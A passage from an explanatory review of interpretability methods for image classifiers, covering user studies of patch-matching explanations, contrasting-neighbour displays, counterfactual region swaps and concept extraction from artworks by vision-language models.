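On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people did best without any explanation. The groups with and without explanations judged different pictures and predictions, so the explanations may not have lowered accuracy, but people need little help to recognise objects such as steel drums. On birds, showing the boxes raised accuracy by about four points, a significant gain for both classifiers.

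The boxes mainly made people more sceptical. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is partly because patch matching selects more varied neighbours and partly because some boxes mark background, which makes the prediction look less trustworthy. The results with hidden boxes favour the second explanation. People rejected 18% of the labels with ordinary whole-image neighbours, 23% with CHM-Corr's neighbours and the boxes hidden, and 34% with the same neighbours and the boxes shown, so changing the neighbours accounts for less of the increase than showing the boxes.

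Scepticism helps when half of the labels are wrong, but a bird classifier with 85% accuracy would make only 150 errors in 1,000 predictions. If people behaved as they did in the study, showing them CHM-Corr's boxes would help them catch about 22 more of those errors but would also lead them to reject about 57 more correct labels, so they would make fewer right decisions overall. The boxes could still be worth showing where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct label.

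A team in which the classifier decides the cases it is confident about, and a person decides the rest, shows the same pattern. On birds, the team was most accurate with ResNet50 and no explanation, at 87.5%, followed by EMD-Corr at 86.9%, whole-image neighbours at 86.7% and CHM-Corr at 86.3%. On ImageNet, the ResNet50 team was again the most accurate, at 88.6%, followed by EMD-Corr at 88.0%, CHM-Corr at 87.9% and whole-image neighbours at 87.2%. Some of these teams did better than either the classifier or the people alone, as Nguyen and colleagues emphasise, but the teams with patch explanations weren't the best on either dataset.

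### Choosing the patches, or choosing better neighbours

In one of two follow-up studies from the same group, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people select which patches the CHM-Corr classifier compares. In one case, the classifier predicted a summer tanager from patches of a bird's body alone, then correctly predicted a cardinal when the user added the beak.

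Eighteen participants with a background in machine learning made 1,400 decisions. They were right 73.6% of the time when they could select patches and 72.7% when they couldn't, a difference that isn't significant. They rejected wrong predictions about equally often, at 59% and 60%. Selecting patches could also mislead them. They rejected a wrong prediction only 53% of the time when the classifier kept it whatever they selected, compared with 65% when a selection led the classifier to the right species. The classifier may keep a prediction because it can't recognise the bird, yet the lack of change can make the prediction seem more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the birds were well centred and clearly visible, so there was little to gain from redirecting the classifier.

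The other follow-up, *PCNN* (2023), returned to whole pictures. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues argue that neighbours from the predicted species mislead people because nearly all of them look like the bird in question, even when the prediction is wrong. *PCNN* therefore shows one neighbour from each of the five most likely species. In a study with 60 people, accuracy on birds was 54.6% with five neighbours from the predicted species and 64.6% with one from each of the five species.

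This gain is larger than the one from boxes, although the studies used different classifiers and participants. It suggests that people had lacked something to compare the bird with. A box around a tern's beak shows them where to look, but if they have never seen the beak of a similar species, they can't judge whether this one is unusual. Contrasting neighbours put the difference on the screen, although people still have to find it themselves.

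### Swapping a region between two images

A display can combine contrast and location by showing which region of one picture would have to look like a region of another for the label to change. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with a picture $I$ and a second picture $I'$ that the network assigns to a different class. The network's convolutional layers, $f$, turn each picture into a grid, and the method replaces some cells of the first grid with cells from the second:

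$$f(I^*) = (\mathbb{1} - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

The list $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. $P$ rearranges the second grid so that any of its cells can go anywhere in the first, and $\circ$ means that each entry of the list multiplies the corresponding cell. The method aims to change the label with as few replacements as possible. Finding the smallest set would take too long, so the method tries every single replacement, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the other class, and repeats until the label changes. For a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the first step alone involves 2,401 trials.

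In one example, the network labels a bird a crested auklet, and the question is why it didn't predict a red-faced cormorant. A heatmap might highlight the crown, neck and beak, although the two birds share many of these features. The counterfactual method picks out the beaks, because replacing the auklet's beak with the cormorant's raises the cormorant's probability most. The explanation depends on the alternative species. Goyal and colleagues found that the method chose the same cell of the first picture 78% of the time when they used different pictures of the same alternative species, but only 42% of the time when they used different alternative species.

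Replacing a single region was rarely enough to change the label of a bird. On average, changing the label required replacing 5.3 of the 49 cells when the two species were similar and 7.4 when the second species was chosen at random. Viewers who see only the first replacement see the most influential difference, but not all the replacements needed to change the prediction.

The method does not take anatomy into account. The chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one case, the other bird's long legs replaced the first bird's head. The researchers also illustrate the replacement by pasting the chosen region onto the first picture, which looks badly wrong when the birds have different poses. The network never processes this composite, because the method replaces activations instead of pixels, and an activation can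 reflect more of the second picture than the chosen region shows.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the regions help people learn to distinguish two species. In each session, a participant classified nine training pictures with a whole example of each species on the screen, then classified five new pictures from memory. After a mistake in training, some participants learned only that they were wrong, while others also saw a heatmap or the pair of regions. The 26 graduate students were right 78.8% of the time with the regions, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% without an explanation. These differences could easily be due to chance. The regions' advantage over no explanation reached 87% confidence, short of the usual 95%, and their advantage over heatmaps reached only 51%. A very small group of nine people with no machine learning background improved from 61.7% to 72.4%.

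Later methods try to make the change easier to understand. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both regions to show the same part, so a head can replace only a head. They report that their explanations were 27% more consistent in this sense than those of a competing method. The restriction makes sense to a viewer, but it could hide an oddity in the network, such as treating long legs as a substitute for a particular head.

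Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, use a generative model to repaint a chosen region of a picture until the prediction changes, leaving the rest as it was. A user can draw the region by hand. The result is a complete picture in which only that region has changed, so the viewer sees the part in its surroundings and can still tell that changing it altered the label. A large region may contain several changes, though, and the viewer again has to work out which of them mattered.

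### Whole artworks and their patches

In all these user studies, researchers showed people whole pictures and varied which pictures they chose or what they marked in them. Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, instead extracted one set of concepts from whole artworks and another from patches of the same artworks. They studied vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. They asked the models which of five styles a work belonged to: Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo or Romanticism.

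The researchers recorded the model's activations at the moment it began to name a style, first for 2,500 whole works and then for 40,000 patches made by cutting each work into a 4 by 4 grid. The model processed each patch separately, as if it were a complete artwork. The researchers then described the activations as sums of concepts, much as CRAFT does. Unlike in CRAFT, only the amount of each concept has to be non-negative, because these models' activations can be negative. A penalty on the amounts keeps the number of concepts per picture small. The whole works yielded 32 concepts and the patches 128.

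Six art historians rated the patch concepts for coherence, with three of them judging each concept from 24 patches. Of the 128 concepts, 93 scored at least 3 out of 5, but 33 of those scored exactly 3, labelled "some shared elements" on the scale. The other 60, fewer than half of all the concepts, scored 4 or 5. The whole-work concepts weren't scored for coherence, so the study doesn't show that patches form more coherent groups than whole works.

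It did compare what the two sets of concepts were about. Whole-work concepts most often reflected a style. A row of Rococo paintings shows that the model recognises Rococo works as similar, but not which features it uses. Patch concepts mostly reflected form, such as dense crosshatching, or content, such as monstrous creatures, which is the precision one would hope to gain from parts. But a single historian sorted the concepts into these categories, and there were four times as many patch concepts as whole-work concepts. A larger set can include finer distinctions, so some of the difference may be due to the number of concepts rather than the use of patches.

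Limpijankit and colleagues then tested whether the patch concepts affect the model's prediction for a whole work. For each style, they blurred the four patches whose concepts were most strongly associated with it. This lowered the probability of the correct style more than blurring four random patches did, and the difference was significant in almost all cases. Blurring the same number of patches each time avoids the problem of unequal areas in ACE's removal test. But the chosen patches may contain more detail than the random ones. In one Romantic painting, the chosen patches showed a ship, birds and water, and blurring a ship removes more information than blurring an empty sky. A stricter control would blur equally detailed patches that the model doesn't associate with the style.

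To explain a new work, the researchers find its strongest whole-work concept and display the patch concepts that are unusually common in works with that concept. They don't look for patch concepts in the new work itself because the activations for a small patch differ too much from those for a complete painting. To score a patch concept, they divide its frequency in works that share the whole-work concept by its frequency in all works and take the logarithm. If stormy water appears in 60% of the works that share the concept and in 20% of all works, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. The display therefore shows what is typical of similar works, and some of it may be absent from the new work. For example, the third patch concept displayed for *The Temptation of St. Anthony* by David Teniers II wasn't reflected in the painting at all.

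The historians judged such displays for 50 works without knowing which concepts the model associated with the style and which were random. They found 17% of the 75 associated concepts absent from the work, compared with 70% of the random ones. They considered 29% of the associated concepts irrelevant to the model's predicted style, compared with more than 90% of the random ones. Although they judged blind, the historians belonged to the research team, so a study with outside experts would be more convincing. The random concepts were also an easy comparison, because the researchers drew them from concepts that were not active for the work.

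Some of the disagreements came from seeing a concept in isolation. The model correctly identified Dante Gabriel Rossetti's *The Garland* as a Romantic work, and one of the concepts displayed consisted mostly of black-and-white prints by Gustave Doré. The historians judged this concept irrelevant to a colour painting. It made sense to them only alongside the work's other concepts, which were all linked to Romanticism.

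### Arrangement, scale and setting

Art historians also judge a work by its composition, which no single patch in a 4 by 4 grid can show. Even twelve patches of faces, hands and drapery don't show whether the figures form a pyramid or a line. Patches of an object likewise don't show how its parts are arranged, though written rules can describe some of the arrangement. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a network's predictions for bee-eaters, a family of birds, with rules about which parts are present. A second set of rules also includes the relationships between parts, and each rule comes with the share of test pictures it explains. Someone has to decide beforehand which relationships to consider.

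When a program enlarges part of an image, the part's original scale is lost. In Pieter Bruegel the Elder's *The Triumph of Death*, a figure is one small element of a huge crowd, but an enlarged patch can make a few figures look like the subject of the work. Displaying the patch inside the painting would correct that impression, but the comparison behind the display may still ignore scale. In the superpixel version of Kenny and colleagues' method, the network compares enlarged segments, so a small segment can match a large one even though the viewer sees both at their original size.

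An image's background can mislead both people and classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues show an ibex against a cloudy sky that the whole-image classifier labelled "parachute" because its nearest neighbours had similar skies. CHM-Corr matched patches of the animal instead and labelled it correctly. Ignoring most of the background helped CHM-Corr, but someone checking the wrong label would still need to see the sky, because it explains the mistake.

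An example from Kenny and colleagues shows why a display may need both the part and the whole. A network labelled a zebra "fence", and the superpixel version linked the blue background and the grass to similar regions in training pictures of fences. A viewer who saw only the whole training picture would have to guess at the cause, and could plausibly blame the likeness between the fence's bars and the zebra's stripes. The patches alone would show blue and green areas that could come from almost any outdoor photograph, with no sign of the zebra.
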